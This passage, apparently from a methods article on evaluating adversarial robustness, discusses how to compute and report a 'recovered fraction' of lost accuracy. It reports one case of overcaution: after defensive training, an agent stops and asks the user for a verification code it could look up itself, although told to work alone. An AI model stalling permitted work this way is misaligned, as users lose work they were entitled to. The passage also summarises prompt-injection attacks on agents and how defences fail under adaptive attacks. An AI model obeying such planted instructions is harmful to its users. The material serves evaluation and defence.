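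*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proves that when p is unknown, the expected score is at least C × A, with C and A as fractions. For the modified model in the running example, this bound is 55%. The bound is correct but not very useful, because a weighted average is never lower than the smaller of its two parts, which here is 66%.

**Errors are rarely equally harmful.** Misfiling a holiday photo is a nuisance, but classifying a malicious program as harmless can shut down a company. Users can account for this by multiplying the clean loss by the harm of an ordinary error and the attacked gain by the harm of an error under attack. If errors under attack are ten times as harmful, the break-even share in the running example falls from 14% to 6 / (6 + 360), or 1.6%. The last column of the table uses the same weighting. The harm ratio matters as much as any of the four scores, and the user has to supply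 it because no benchmark can.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) derives a simpler formula for the break-even share by assuming that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and every attack on a robust one fails. The share is then the loss of clean accuracy divided by the ordinary model's clean accuracy, which is 6/90, or 6.7%, in the running example. The actual share in that example is twice as high because some attacks on the robust model succeed and some on the ordinary model fail.

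The same analysis adds the extra cost of robust training. Under its assumptions, if 10% of inputs are attacked, the robust model in the running example prevents 0.10 × 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.03 errors per prediction, so an error must cost at least 33 times the extra training cost per prediction for the robust model to pay for itself.

A model's accuracy can also be too low to be useful. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, give the example of a machine that sorts mail by reading handwriting, where an error rate above 5% would cost more than the machine saves. They average a model's accuracy over attacks of different sizes, but count any accuracy below a chosen threshold as zero. With a threshold of 70% on CIFAR images, training against a modest attack budget scored higher than training against larger ones, because the larger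 budgets reduced accuracy where it was above the threshold and improved it only where it was already too low to count.

The effect on the break-even share can be large. If the system in the running example is useless below 70%, the modified model's 66% counts as zero, and no attack share justifies the modified training. If the threshold is 60%, the 66% counts in full and the default model's 30% counts as zero, so the break-even share falls to 6 / (6 + 66), or 8%.

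**Attackers respond to defenses.** The formula treats p, the share of hostile queries, as fixed. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) calls this share a property of each environment and sets it at 50% in its main experiments. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) points out that most papers assume either 0% or 100%, and models the attacker and defender as players in a game, with costs on both sides. The game model is more realistic wherever attacks take effort. In the running example, an attack turns two out of three right answers wrong on the default model but only about one in five on the modified model, so some attackers would give up if they faced the modified model.

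Suppose attackers supply 12% of the default model's inputs. Its expected score is 82.8, and the modified model's would be 81.8 at the same share, so the default model is the better choice if the share doesn't change. But if the modified training discourages most attackers and the share falls to 2%, the modified model's expected score is 83.6, which is higher than the default model's 82.8 even though 12% is below the break-even share. This deterrence is hard to measure before deployment. Attackers may also respond by trying harder, which lowers A_m instead of p.

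The clean score can also depend on p. Some defences in *The Adaptive Arms Race* learn from a stream of queries, half of them hostile. When the hostile queries stopped and the defences kept their old settings, clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points. This drop is small, but several of the best robust models differ from their undefended versions by only a few points.

### Reporting the scores separately

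All these corrections need C and A, so if a paper reports both scores, readers can apply whichever correction they prefer. For image classifiers, these two scores per model are enough, because readers can use them to calculate the attack success rate that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also report.

An early proposal along these lines came with BUZz, a defence that refuses to label pictures lying between two classes. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, measure the total fall from an undefended model without an attacker to a defended model with one:

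total fall = (C_d − C_m) + C_m × attack success rate

The second term is C_m − A_m, so the sum is C_d − A_m. In the running example it is 6 + 18 = 24 points. This is the part of the default model's drop that the modified training fails to recover:

C_d − A_m = (1 − R)(C_d − A_d)

With R = 60% and a drop of 60 points, that is again 24. Mahmood and colleagues note that a defence is no improvement if its total fall is at least as large as the undefended model's drop. This happens when R is zero or less. They also advise reporting C_m with the total fall, since the same total can be split very differently. For example, a model that scores 70 on clean inputs and 66 under attack has the same total fall as one that scores 84 and 66. Their own defence kept the success rate of black-box attacks below 11% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 18 points.

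Measuring an agent's robustness requires a third number, because an agent can do what the user wants, what the attacker wants, both or neither. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Its method trains one model to write planted instructions, with a bonus for strategies unlike those it has already found, and then trains the agent on the results. The table compares this method with three defences that don't change the agent's training. The agent is Qwen3-4B, and the figures under attack are averages over five pre-written attacks on AgentDojo.

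| | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done, under attack | Attack success | Recovered fraction, task completion | Reduction in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.86 | 44.48 | 33.29 | | |
| Sandwiching | 60.82 | 49.14 | 17.10 | 27% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 63.92 | 25.52 | 10.29 | −109% | 69% |
| CaMeL | 57.73 | 37.05 | 1.71 | −43% | 95% |
| PIPETTE | 64.95 | 57.86 | 0.48 | 77% | 99% |

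PromptGuard lowers attack success by more than two-thirds, but under attack the agent completes far fewer tasks than it would with no defence. Without an attack, it completes two more tasks out of 97, probably by chance. PromptGuard discards any tool output that it flags, including the hotel prices or bank details that the agent needs. CaMeL, which draws up the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, has a milder version of the same problem. Sandwiching, which only repeats the user's request after each tool output, blocks far fewer attacks but helps users more than either.

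Training against attacks can also make an agent more resistant to them without helping it complete more tasks under attack. On GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE cut attack success from 47.29% to 2.24%, a reduction of 95%, but the share of tasks completed under attack went from 25.00% to 24.19%. The untrained agent completed 50.52% of tasks without an attack, so the recovered fraction for task completion is −3%.

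Conversely, high task completion can hide a successful attack. He and colleagues let a search program rewrite its planted instructions up to 248 times per case against Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model. The undefended agent still completed 97.5% of the users' tasks, so there was no performance drop to recover and R is meaningless. But the attacker succeeded in 70% of cases. Since these percentages add up to 167.5, the agent must have completed the user's task and also done what the attacker wanted in at least 67.5% of cases.

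The same arithmetic limits safe completion, the share of cases in which the agent does the user's task and not the attacker's. Safe completion must be at least task completion minus attack success, and at most the smaller of task completion and 100% minus attack success.

| Qwen3.6-27B under the adaptive search | Tasks done, under attack | Attack success | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.5 | 70 | 27.5 to 30 |
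| SecOPD | 92.5 | 30 | 62.5 to 70 |
| PIPETTE | 90 | 5 | 85 to 90 |

PIPETTE ranks last on task completion alone but first by a wide margin on safe completion. Its training already rewards the agent for safe completion, so publishing that rate would be a small step. For GPT-OSS-20B, safe completion was between 0% and 25% before the training and between 22% and 24% after it, so the training may have improved it greatly or not at all.

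The results table still needs a separate column for task completion without an attack, because training against planted instructions can make an agent distrust everything it reads. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to change a password. The site sends a verification code, which the agent can look up with its tools. The original model finds the code and completes the task. After defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code, although the user has told it to work alone.

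Dhouib and colleagues aim for a defended agent that behaves under attack as the undefended agent does when there is no attack. For task completion, that means R = 100%. On AgentDojo with a Gemma model, their method and an older one, SecAlign++, resisted attacks equally well. But when there was no attack, their method lowered task completion by 1 point and SecAlign++ lowered it by 7.

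## How the choice of attack sets the result

Each recovered fraction in the earlier sections applies only to one attack at one budget. If the evaluator uses a stronger or weaker attack on the same two models, R changes, sometimes from strongly negative to strongly positive.

### R at different budgets

The scores in this table are invented. Default training gives a clean score of 95, modified training gives 86, and the budget grows in equal steps.

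| Budget | A_d | A_m | R | Drop reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 86 | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | 90 | 85.5 | −90% | 90% |
| 2 | 60 | 84 | 69% | 94% |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 92% |
| 4 | 0 | 70 | 74% | 83% |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 53% | 62% |
| 6 | 0 | 25 | 26% | 36% |

At budget 1, the attack lowers the default model's score by 5 points and the modified model's by only half a point. The modified model still scores lower under attack because it started 9 points lower, so R = (85.5 − 90) / (95 − 90) = −90%. The drop reduction for the same four scores is +90%, because it leaves out the 9-point difference in clean scores, which is almost twice the default model's drop.

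At still smaller budgets, the numerator of R approaches C_m − C_d, or −9, and the denominator approaches zero, so R falls without limit. Under a very weak attack, R therefore mostly reflects the method's loss of clean performance, magnified by the small denominator. If a method loses no clean performance, its R doesn't fall this way, but the small denominator still makes it unstable.

R is zero at a budget slightly above 1, where the two attacked scores cross, and in this table it peaks at budget 3. From budget 4 onwards the default model's attacked score is zero, so R is A_m / C_d, as it was in the RobustBench comparisons. R can then only stay level or fall, because the denominator is fixed and a larger budget cannot raise the modified model's score against a competent attacker. The same training would appear to recover 80% of the loss if tested only at budget 3, and to make the loss worse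 if tested only at budget 1.

The choice of budget can also reverse the ranking of several methods. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with five methods. Two of the methods use "maximum margin regularisation" (MMR), which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The table gives the accuracies under attack, in percent.

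| Cap per pixel | Default training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | MMR with adversarial training | MMR for several kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40 | 62 | 57 | 58 | 46 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 32 | 43 | 37 | 26 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

All four robust methods are compared with the same default model, so ranking them by recovered fraction, R, gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy under attack. Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest cap, 1/255, where its R is 1.3 times that of the robust-loss method, and last at the largest cap, 8/255, where the ratio is 0.3. These ratios do not depend on the default model's clean accuracy.

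Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and two classifiers where one is more robust than the other at every budget on the first list and less robust at every budget on the second.

A training method can also be tuned to a known test budget. If it moves the decision boundary just past the tested distance, it scores well at that budget but may gain little beyond it. For one of the MMR methods, Risse and colleagues found that the accuracy curves on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing bend at about the budget used in training, which they read as a possible sign of such overfitting.

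The evaluator should set the attack budget from the threat model before seeing any results. The data also limit how large the budget can be. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest distance between two pictures of different classes, where distance is the largest difference in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. With a budget of half that distance, an attacker could turn the two closest pictures into the same picture, and no classifier could then label both correctly. For traffic signs, half the distance is about 9/255, just above the budget of 8/255 that is standard for CIFAR-10.

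For systems that act over time, the budget also includes how often the attacker may interfere. *ARB4WM*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues whose recovery score matches R, tests agents that steer simulated robots from camera images. On four tasks and across a range of budgets, the agent R2-Dreamer kept an average of 52% of the maximum score when the attacker changed every frame, 74% when it changed every second frame and 93% when it changed every fourth. The agent kept 71% when the attack came in the first half of an episode and 78% when it came in the second half, although both attacks changed the same number of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the agent carrying early errors forward in its memory.

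### Curves, and the areas under them

An evaluator can avoid relying on one budget by plotting the attacked score against many. Carlini and colleagues recommend such plots mainly as a check on the attack. The attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows, and it should reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes describing a model's robustness by the whole curve instead of the score at one budget. The practice was slow to spread. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 gave results for only one budget and five examined a wide range.

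A curve of accuracy against the size of the change also shows how large a change the attacker needs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, gives the median size of the smallest change that fools each model on CIFAR-10. Under one iterated attack, it is 0.002 for an ordinary network and 0.030 for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, about fifteen times as large. This comparison doesn't require choosing a cap on the change, but it describes only the typical picture. The adversarially trained network's accuracy is close to 50% at the usual cap of 8/255, or 0.031, because that cap is almost equal to the network's median.

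Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the attack's effort, measured in iterations or queries to the model. Limiting effort makes sense for an outsider who has to pay for queries or might attract attention, but it makes little sense for an attacker who has a copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000. They advise increasing the number of iterations until doubling it no longer makes the attack more successful.

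Two curves that cross do not give a simple ranking, and several researchers have therefore used the area under the curve as a summary. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, divide the area by the model's own clean accuracy and by the width of the range of budgets:

normalised area = (area under the attacked-accuracy curve) / (C × width of the range)

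The normalised area is 1 if the attack never lowers the score and close to 0 if almost any change defeats the model. It equals one minus the relative drop averaged over the range. In the invented example, joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 217.5 for the default model and 425 for the modified one. The normalised areas are 217.5 / (95 × 6) = 38% and 425 / (86 × 6) = 82%.

Because this is an average of relative drops, it has the same weaknesses they do. Kunhardt and colleagues warn that it can mislead when two tests have different chance levels, for example when one has two classes and the other has ten. They also found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 sometimes rose again at large budgets. They used a one-step attack with budgets of up to 0.3, and they attribute the rise to pictures so distorted that performance moves towards chance. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget,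 since an attacker with a larger budget may still make the smaller change. By Carlini and colleagues' check, the rise is a sign that the attack was too weak at those budgets.

*ARB4WM* calls its area measure "clean-normalised", but the divisor is a constant, 1,000 for one set of tasks and 1 for the other. This puts the tasks on a common scale but doesn't adjust for how well each agent performs without an attack. On the first set, the agents Dreamer and Dreamer-Pro average 943 and 859 without an attack, so Dreamer-Pro would have the smaller area even if no attack had any effect.

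The spacing of the budgets also affects the result. Some of the benchmark's comparisons use only budgets of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. An agent with a perfect clean score and a score of zero at the other three budgets would still get a normalised area of 0.17, because the area includes the space under a straight line between the scores at 0 and 0.04, even though no scores were measured between those budgets.

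The recovered fraction has an area version too. It divides the area between the two models' attacked curves by the area between the default model's clean score and its attacked curve:

(425 − 217.5) / (570 − 217.5) = 59%

where 570 is the default model's clean score of 95 times the width of 6. In effect this averages R over the budgets and weights each budget by the default model's drop there, so the weakest attacks hardly count. A plain average of the six values of R in the table is only 35%, because the −90% at budget 1 counts as much as any other value. Zhang and colleagues average their recovery score in the plain way.

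The area version of R still depends on where the range of budgets ends. In the example, it is 13% if the range stops at budget 2, 68% at 4, and 59% at 6. It falls to 24% if the range continues to 12 and both models score zero from 7 onwards. The choice of range usually matters less than the choice of a single budget, but it can still decide the result.

*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) measures the area between a model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier, up to the point where they meet, so no end point has to be chosen. If the curve is roughly a straight line, the area is about half the product of the clean accuracy above the naive level and the size of change at which the model loses its predictive power. One of the study's networks has 68.4% clean accuracy on a ten-class problem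 and loses its predictive power at a change of about 0.07. This gives ½ × 0.07 × (0.684 − 0.1) = 0.0204, close to the measured 0.0197. A network with only 39.2% clean accuracy that lost its predictive power at 0.14 would get the same 0.0204. As with drop reduction, robustness can make up for lost clean accuracy in this measure, so readers need the clean score next to it.

### Weak attacks flatter weak methods

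Two attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in strength. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on testing neural networks and found none that used the strongest attacks available to measure robustness. To find out how much this matters, they fine-tuned existing CIFAR-10 models and attacked them in three ways, each capped at 8/255. The table shows the accuracies and, in brackets, the recovered fractions calculated from them.

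| | Clean | One-step attack | Iterated attack | RobustBench's standard battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 94.8 | 30.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 86.5 | 68.9 (60%) | 85.0 (90%) | 36.6 (39%) |
| The same, with examples chosen by neuron coverage | 75.1 | 67.9 (58%) | 68.8 (73%) | 23.8 (25%) |
| Gowal 2021, before fine-tuning | 87.5 | 70.4 (62%) | 66.3 (70%) | 63.4 (67%) |

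Neuron coverage measures how many of a network's units a set of inputs activates, and software testers have used it to choose test cases. The model fine-tuned on examples chosen by neuron coverage classified 67.9% of pictures correctly under the one-step attack, but only 23.8% under the standard battery of attacks.

The three defended models look almost equally good under the one-step attack, with recovered fractions between 58% and 62%. Under the standard battery, the fractions are 25%, 39% and 67%. Only the Gowal 2021 model has nearly the same recovered fraction under all three attacks.

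The adversarially fine-tuned model looks most robust under the iterated attack. Its accuracy was 85.0% under that attack, almost its clean score, but 68.9% under the simpler one-step attack. Carlini and colleagues list a weaker result from the iterated attack as a basic warning sign, because it should do at least as well as a one-step attack. Ghamizi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the same kind of iterated attack, so it had probably learned to resist that attack in particular.

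The last row shows that a stronger attack can also raise R for a sound model. Switching from the one-step to the iterated attack cut the Gowal model's accuracy from 70.4% to 66.3%, but R rose from 62% to 70% because the accuracy of the default, undefended model fell much further, from 30.5% to zero. A weak attack can therefore inflate R, if the modified model keeps its accuracy only because the attack is weak, or deflate it, if the default model does.

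In Dong and colleagues' results, the adversarially trained network and a defence called ADP, which trains several networks to make different mistakes, both score 56.0% under a one-step attack. Under an iterated attack with the same cap, the adversarially trained network scores 48.3% and ADP scores 12.2%.

### Copied and adaptive attacks

An attack that works well on the default model may fail on the modified one because the evaluator did not build it for that model. The evaluator can reuse one model's attacked inputs on another or search for new ones for each model. Searching again takes longer, and some evaluators have skipped it.

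Dong and colleagues ran both kinds of test at a cap of 8/255. For the copied attacks, they made the altered pictures on a substitute network and then tested each model on them. The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.6%. TRADES, in the third column, is a later form of adversarial training.

| | Ordinary network | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated attack made for each model | 0.0 | 48.3 | 56.8 | 12.2 |
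| Iterated attack copied from a substitute | 70.3 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| R, with direct attacks on both models | | 52% | 61% | 13% |
| R, with copied attacks on both models | | 0% | 9% | 5% |
| R, with a direct attack on the ordinary network and a copied one on the defended | | 76% | 78% | 77% |

These networks come from different research groups and do not all share an architecture, so the values of R do not isolate the effect of training. They do show how reusing attack inputs affects R. The last row shows how an evaluator can be misled. Attacking the default model directly but testing the modified model on ready-made inputs gives a low A_d and a high A_m. All three defences then seem to recover about three-quarters of the loss, even though ADP recovers only 13% when the attacker takes the defence into account.

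Copying the attack to both models has the opposite effect. The ordinary network lost only about 22 points to the copied attack, so the defences had little to recover. The two adversarially trained networks lost fewer points, but their clean accuracies were 5 and 8 points lower to begin with, which cancelled all or most of the benefit. ADP did not lower clean accuracy, which was 94.1%, but it lost about as many points to the copied attack as the ordinary network did. The comparison is fair if the attacker has no access to either model, but that is a different threat model. The evaluator should give the attacker the same knowledge of both models.

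Copied attacks are still useful for checking direct ones. An attacker who can see the whole model has every option an outsider has, so a direct attack should never do worse than a copied one. If copied inputs fool a model more often than inputs made for it, the direct attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues say that testing only with non-adaptive attacks has very limited value, because resisting them is the least a defence should do.

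*ARB4WM*, published in June 2026, measures the difference. Zhang and colleagues tested four *world-model agents*, which learn to predict how their surroundings will respond and use those predictions to choose actions. Of the 20 simulated tasks, ten used a robot arm and ten involved balance and movement. On eight of the 20, the researchers added a filter that compressed or smoothed each picture or added noise to it before the agent received it. They calculated the recovery score twice, once against attacks designed without accounting for the filter and once against attacks designed to account for it. The *adaptive gap* is the average score against the first kind of attack minus the average against the second.

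The filters are input defences and leave the agent's training unchanged. Compression and smoothing recovered the most under attacks not designed to counter them, but much of that recovery disappeared under adaptive attacks. Added noise had a smaller adaptive gap, but only because it recovered little, and its recovery was sometimes negative. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if recovery under the adaptive attack is high.

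The average also hides large differences between tasks. The filters helped most when the agent had to slide a plate and least when it had to balance a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smoothing blurs the thin pole that the agent needs to see, while the plate and its surroundings remain recognisable.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference between fixed and adaptive attacks for a method that does change the training. The paper compares its own training method with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method that trains a language model on simple, fixed examples of planted instructions. Both start from Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives the share of AgentDojo cases where the attacker succeeded and the reduction from the undefended model. This reduction equals R if the attacker's goal never comes about without an attack.

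| | Fixed attack texts | Adaptive attack, up to 800 attempts per case |
|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | 26.9 | 81.3 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2 (92%) | 78.8 (3%) |
| SecPO | 0.0 (100%) | 8.8 (89%) |

Both methods seem almost completely effective against the fixed texts, but under the adaptive attack, Meta-SecAlign gives almost no protection against a persistent attacker. The adaptive test used 80 cases, so the difference between 81.3% and 78.8% is two cases, which could easily be chance. The difference between Meta-SecAlign and SecPO is 56 cases. SecPO also did not reduce performance when there was no attacker, since the agent completed 90.7% of the tasks, compared with 89.7% for the undefended model.

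Meta-SecAlign fails in the same way outside AgentDojo. On a test of instruction following, it reduced the success rate of fixed attack texts from 98.9% to 2.9%, but three adaptive attacks still succeeded in 90% to 94% of cases. For one of the three, Chen and colleagues trained a new attacker against each model.

SecPO's training examples came from a search against a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers reused them for the 27-billion-parameter model without searching again. The reused attacks were good enough for training in this case, but they would not have been good enough for the test.

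### When accuracy rises under attack

A recovered fraction above 100% can mean that the model has learned to recognise the attack, even though it looks like an excellent result. Imam (2026) describes one such case in *Zuse*. Zuse is a family of models that read a document and choose from a fixed set of options instead of writing text. To make them resist planted instructions, Imam added notes to the training documents telling the model to choose a particular option, but kept the correct answer unchanged.

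The first results seemed very good. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the model followed the planted note fell from 37.6% to 0.2%. Accuracy was 75.6% without an attack and 81.7% with one, so the attack apparently improved accuracy.

The result came from the training data, where every planted note named a wrong option, so the model could learn that any option named in a note was wrong. The notes in the test also always named a wrong option, which let the model rule out one answer before reading the rest of the document. Such a model has not learned to ignore planted text, and a note that named the right option would probably have pushed it towards a wrong one.

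Imam then changed the training so that some notes named the correct option. The results looked worse but reflected the model's robustness more accurately. Accuracy was 75.5% without an attack and 71.9% with one, and the model chose the named option in 16.8% of cases, compared with 9.6% when there was no note. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the new run differed from the first in one other respect, and each was a single training run. The final 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.6% under attack.

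The formula for attack success shows the warning. With 9.6% as the base rate, taken from the second run, the first run gives

R = (37.6 − 0.2) / (37.6 − 9.6) = 134%

and the second gives 74%. A rate of 0.2% should have raised suspicion by itself, because a model that simply ignored the notes would still pick the named option about one time in ten.

R can exceed 100% for legitimate reasons, as it did when a change to a pipeline of agents raised the pipeline's fault-free score by 30 points. Comparing the modified model's attacked score with its own clean score is a more specific test. Kunhardt and colleagues assume that the attacked score never exceeds the clean one, because an attack is supposed to lower the score. A rise of a fraction of a point may be noise, but a rise of 6 points needs an explanation. Imam recommends checking whether accuracy improves under attack when evaluating robustness.

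### The worst attack or the average

An evaluator who has run several attacks has to combine the results. Suppose a model gets 100 items right without an attack. One attack breaks 40 of them and a second breaks a different 40. Each attack alone leaves a score of 60, so the average and the lower of the two scores are both 60. But an attacker who tries both attacks on every item breaks 80, which leaves a score of 20.

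Carlini and colleagues recommend the last of these figures, which counts an item as correct only if the model survives every attack on it. They argue that a defence has to stop whatever the attacker chooses, and the attacker will choose what works. Counting item by item also settles comparisons in which one defence does better against one attack and a second defence does better against another. They add that in practice the single worst attack often gives nearly the same result as the item-by-item count.

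For SecPO on the instruction-following test, the three adaptive attacks succeeded in 13.3%, 12.5% and 1.8% of cases. The average is 9.2%, but an attacker who knew these results would not use the third attack. If all three ran on the same cases, the share in which at least one succeeded is between 13.3% (if the successes overlap completely) and 27.6% (if they never overlap). A security claim should use that share, or at least the 13.3%.

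The rule for choosing the attack has to apply to both the default and the modified model. In *ARB4WM*, no attack was the strongest in all 80 combinations of agent and task. One did the most damage in 32, another in 28, and the other three in the remaining 20. If an evaluator uses only the attack that hurts the default model most, a modified model that is more vulnerable to a different attack will look more robust than it is.

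Averages have the advantage of using more of the evidence. A worst-case figure depends on which attack worked best and how much effort the evaluator put in, so two laboratories can get different figures for the same model. Many methods also score near zero under a very strong attack, so a worst case can't distinguish them. An average over a fixed set of attacks changes less between evaluations and can still show which method is generally harder to break.

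Including weak attacks also raises an average. The overall averages in *ARB4WM* include random noise, which is a baseline and not an attack. The table shows the effect for two of the agents. The values are normalised areas, and the worst attack is the one with the lowest mean over the ten tasks.

| | Average with random noise | Average of the five attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, R2-Dreamer | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
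| Robot arm, Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Balance and movement, R2-Dreamer | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Balance and movement, Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

R2-Dreamer is ahead in every column, so any of the three summaries would do for choosing between these two agents. But the scores themselves depend on the summary. On the robot-arm tasks, the average with noise is 0.14 to 0.16 higher than the result under the worst attack, and someone deciding whether an agent is safe to use needs the worst-attack result.

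When robust accuracy is counted item by item, as in the standard definition, the attacked score can never exceed the clean score, so the rise from 75.6% to 81.7% in the first Zuse run would not have shown. Evaluators who report a worst case should therefore also publish the raw score under each attack.

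## Averaging over tasks, small denominators and error bars

Most studies test a training method on several tasks, and each task has its own recovered fraction. When an evaluator combines these fractions, one task that the attack barely affected can outweigh all the others. The table shows two invented tasks with the same number of items.

| | C_d | A_d | A_m | Drop, C_d − A_d | Gain, A_m − A_d | R |
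|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 30 | 66 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Task 2 | 90 | 88 | 80 | 2 | −8 | −400% |
| Sum | | | | 62 | 28 | 45% |

The mean of the two values of R is −170%. Dividing the summed gains by the summed drops gives 28/62, or 45%.

The mean of the ratios is the average share of a task's drop that the training method recovers, and it counts every task equally, however small the drop. The ratio of the sums is the share of the default model's total drop under attack that the method recovers. It is also an average of the two values of R, but weighted by the drops, so task 2 has a weight of 2/62, or 3%. The area version of R in the previous section weights budgets in the same way.

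The ratio of the sums is usually the better summary because it weights each task by the number of points lost, which is the loss users experience. A single task with a very large drop can dominate it, so the scores for each task still belong in the paper.

The order of averaging and dividing also matters for similar measures in other research. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined a "circuit", a small part of the language model GPT-2 that other researchers had identified as working out who receives something in a sentence. The test disables the rest of the network and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one remains. The circuit's discoverers averaged the preferences over all sentences before dividing the circuit's average by the full model's, and got 87%. When Miller and colleagues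 divided for each sentence and then averaged, the percentages were substantially higher. Some individual sentences had values of tens of thousands of percent.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains why averaging ratios is unreliable. If the denominator is normally distributed, the ratio has no expected value, because a few denominators are close to zero and produce enormous ratios. In simulations with 20 and with 500 pairs of measurements, the mean of the individual ratios was often biased, and its confidence intervals became less accurate with more data. Discarding extreme ratios made the mean less variable but did not remove the bias. Dividing the mean numerator by the mean denominator avoids most of these problems, because averaging first makes a denominator near zero less likely.

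### Leaving out tasks, or changing the measure

An evaluator could leave out tasks on which the attack causes no clear drop. Without task 2, the result is a sensible 60%. But this also hides the 8 points that the modified model loses on task 2, which are the only sign in the example that the training does harm where the attack is weak. Leaving out such tasks therefore favours methods that reduce clean accuracy, because R mostly reflects that loss when the drop is small. Leaving them out is harmless if the paper also reports the gain in points on those tasks, which here is −8.

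The evaluator should fix the cut-off before testing and apply it to the default model only. Even then, a task can pass the cut-off by chance. Suppose the true scores are C_d = 90, A_d = 82 and A_m = 84, so that R is 2/8, or 25%. If the default model happens to score 79 under attack, the task passes a 10-point cut-off, and R becomes 5/11, or 45%. The unusually low score both gets the task included and raises R. Choosing the tasks from one set of runs and calculating R from another prevents this.

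Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, gave up the ratio for most of their results. They studied models that score how likely two passages are to have the same author. To find out which layers of the network matter, they fed a model a passage by the wrong author, replaced one layer's internal values with those from a passage by the right author, and measured how far the score recovered:

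recovery = (patched score − wrong-author score) / (right-author score − wrong-author score)

This formula has the same form as R but uses different scores. The analysis included only cases in which the model scored the right author higher, so the denominator was always positive, but it could still be very small. Tiny changes in the score then produced enormous percentages. Excluding only cases with no drop would not have prevented this.

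Kulumba and colleagues use *rank recovery* for their main results. This is the share of cases in which the model still ranks the right author above the wrong one after the replacement. It always lies between 0 and 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Rank recovery was too coarse to track how the models developed during training, so for that they went back to percentage recovery and accepted extreme values on the graph.

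A rough equivalent for attacks is the share of tasks on which the modified model scores higher under attack than the default model. In the example, this is one out of two. This measure treats a gain of 36 points the same as a gain of one point.

Clipping is another option. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses a measure that, in the notation used here, is

1 − min( |C_d − A_m| / |C_d − A_d| , 1 )

This equals R when R is between 0 and 100%. Negative values become zero, so the two tasks average 30%, and a training method that makes a model much worse gets the same score as one that does nothing. Values above 100% count against the method, so an R of 109% becomes 91%. That makes sense in *Query Circuits*, where part of a network is supposed to reproduce the behaviour of the whole, but not for a training method, which should get credit for beating the default model's clean score.

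### The standard error of R

R depends on three measured scores, each with its own sampling error. If the evaluator measured them on separate sets of items, the variance of R is approximately

Var(R) = [ Var(A_m) + (1 − R)² Var(A_d) + R² Var(C_d) ] / (C_d − A_d)²

The formula approximates R as linear near the measured values. An error in A_m carries over fully to the gain. An error in A_d changes both the gain and the drop, which partly cancels it and leaves a fraction 1 − R. An error in C_d affects only the drop. Dividing by the squared drop then magnifies all three.

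An accuracy p measured on n items has variance p(1 − p)/n. With 500 items for each score in the running example, the three terms in the numerator are 0.000449, 0.000067 and 0.000065, which sum to 0.000581. Dividing the square root of that sum, 0.0241, by the drop of 0.6 gives a standard error of 0.040, or 4 percentage points. Extra test items help most when used to measure A_m, because it contributes more than three-quarters of the variance.

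In the next table, the drop shrinks while C_d stays at 90, R stays at 60%, and every score still comes from 500 items. The last two columns give two kinds of 95% interval.

| Drop | A_d | A_m | Standard error of R, in points | R ± 1.96 standard errors | Fieller's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 66 | 4 | 52% to 68% | 52% to 68% |
| 30 | 60 | 78 | 7 | 46% to 74% | 45% to 74% |
| 10 | 80 | 86 | 19 | 23% to 97% | 18% to 100% |
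| 5 | 85 | 88 | 36 | −10% to 130% | −58% to 184% |
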